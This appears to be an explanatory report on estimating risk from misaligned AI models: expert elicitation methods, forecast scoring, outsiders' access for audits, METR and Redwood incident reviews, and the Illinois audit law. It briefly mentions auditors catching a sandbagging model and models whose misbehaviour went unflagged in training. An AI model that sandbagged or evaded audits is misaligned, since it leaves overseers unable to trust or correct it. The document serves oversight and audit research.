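The most detailed published attempt covers people who misuse AI for cyberattacks, but its method would also apply to misaligned models. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) split each kind of attack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the resulting damage. They asked experts how these would change if attackers had AI that could solve increasingly hard test problems.

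Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part, following a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The experts then discuss their reasons in a workshop and privately give a second set of answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the protocol reduces overconfidence, and recommends keeping the same experts for a whole model because the estimates inform one another.

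This process can take weeks or months, and a single ransomware scenario called for up to 50 estimates from each expert. An earlier workshop, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), lasted two hours and allowed 15 minutes for each of five tasks. The organisers gave participants a starting probability of 25%, which makes the answers easier to compare but may pull them towards 25%.

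Murray and colleagues found that the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The disagreement grew as the AI became more capable. The experts also differed widely in how well they thought they could judge their own uncertainty. In the models, current AI raised the expected damage in seven of nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. If the pattern holds for audits, experts will agree more closely about an audit's sensitivity than about the harm from a missed model, and they will agree least about future systems.

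They calculate the total risk from each expert's answers before combining the experts, an approach worth copying. Suppose one expert puts the chance of misalignment at 2% and the chance of catastrophe from a misaligned model at 1%, while another says 30% and 20%. Averaging each factor first gives 16% × 10.5%, or about 1.7%. Averaging the two experts' totals, 0.02% and 6%, gives about 3%. Averaging the factors first understates the risk because experts who are pessimistic about one factor tend to be pessimistic about the other.

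A larger panel is possible if the questions are broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. They estimated the severity of harm from each risk over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumed pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Experts on misalignment could estimate the harm from a misaligned model that an audit missed, with and without the developer's current safeguards. But people could qualify for that panel with two years in a relevant job or three substantive publications, and many people with those qualifications would know little about a particular company's monitoring.

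*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants thought that meaningful estimates need people who know both the risk domain and AI development, and that such people are especially rare. Many of the people with this expertise for audits work at the companies whose models are being audited.

Simulated experts are cheaper than human ones. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity specialists. Its probability estimates were close to the humans', but it predicted smaller increases in the quantities and a lower total risk, and its estimates were less uncertain. A developer that relied on it could publish a lower, less uncertain figure with no evidence that it was more accurate. Some workshop participants worried that nobody had validated the approach, though there was strong interest in testing it.

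Experts can earn trust by forecasting questions that will soon be resolved, such as whether a blind audit will catch a given organism. A standard measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a catch counts as 1 and a miss as 0. A lower average score is better. An expert who gave an 80% chance of a catch scores 0.04 if the audit succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. Experts can expect their best average score when they report the probability they actually believe.

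The ranges can be scored too. If an expert gives 20 ranges with 90% confidence, about 18 should contain the truth. If only 12 do, the expert is overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would get 12 or fewer right only about once in 2,400 attempts. This test can identify poor judges fairly quickly, but it can't show that anyone is good at judging catastrophes, because telling a true probability of 0.1% from one of 1% takes hundreds of resolved cases.

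### What outside checkers need

Most of these studies depend on material that only the developer holds. To check whether a clean result depends on one particular probe, outsiders need the weights, or at least the ability to run their own tools on the activations. Permission to train the model also matters, because the auditors in the sandbagging game caught one of the models by training it.

The training history would show whether the developer had trained on the audit's results, and a record of failed audits would show how many models it had tried before one passed. An outside team could also slip its own model organisms in among the models the developer audits, which would test the whole process on cases the developer didn't choose.

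METR's proposal for investigating serious incidents covers much of this. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, the researchers would also retrain models without parts of that data to see what caused the behaviour. The Decoder does not mention activations.

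Security is the main argument against sharing so much. According to its list of updates, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Stolen weights would be a far greater loss than a stolen key, but outsiders can avoid most of that danger by working on the developer's own machines, where they can run tools on the weights without taking a copy.

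Recent arrangements fall well short of this. For its risk assessment in early 2026, METR had access to four developers' most capable internal models and to those models' unedited written reasoning. METR (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, two of its staff and one Redwood Research researcher spent six days in total at OpenAI. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, and their review did not cover the earlier incidents from training, where the warnings had begun.

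Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* adds that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, and that the investigators took no payment. A commenter on the LessWrong copy praised their work but objected to calling it truly independent, since their access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That dependence puts pressure on the investigators even though they were not paid.

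### Agreements, pledges and the Illinois law

METR's 2026 agreement with Anthropic is wider. Anthropic lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the four break-ins and lets employees share confidential information. The two can agree to extend the initial eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary. Anthropic's description of the agreement doesn't mention weights or activations. The agreement also covers an investigation after the fact, not an audit before release.

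In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to this and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An evaluator inside the company is more likely to hear of a failed audit than one who receives a finished report. But working there does not by itself give evaluators permission to run interpretability tools, so how much these pledges help interpretability audits depends on the detailed terms.

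Illinois has the most far-reaching audit law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires audits of frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

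A developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days. This summary may leave out the failed tests and error rates that outsiders would need for their own calculations.

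Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Crowell & Moring writes that the auditor examines "model risks and mitigations". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that an auditor with technical expertise in safety audits the developer's compliance with the Act and assesses its internal controls. Latham & Watkins also calls it a compliance audit. If the audit covers only compliance, an auditor could confirm that a company followed its procedures without learning whether those procedures would catch a misaligned model. None of the three descriptions mentions interpretability. A developer could probably comply without doing any interpretability audits unless its published safety framework promises them, in which case it might have to show the auditor that it carried them out.
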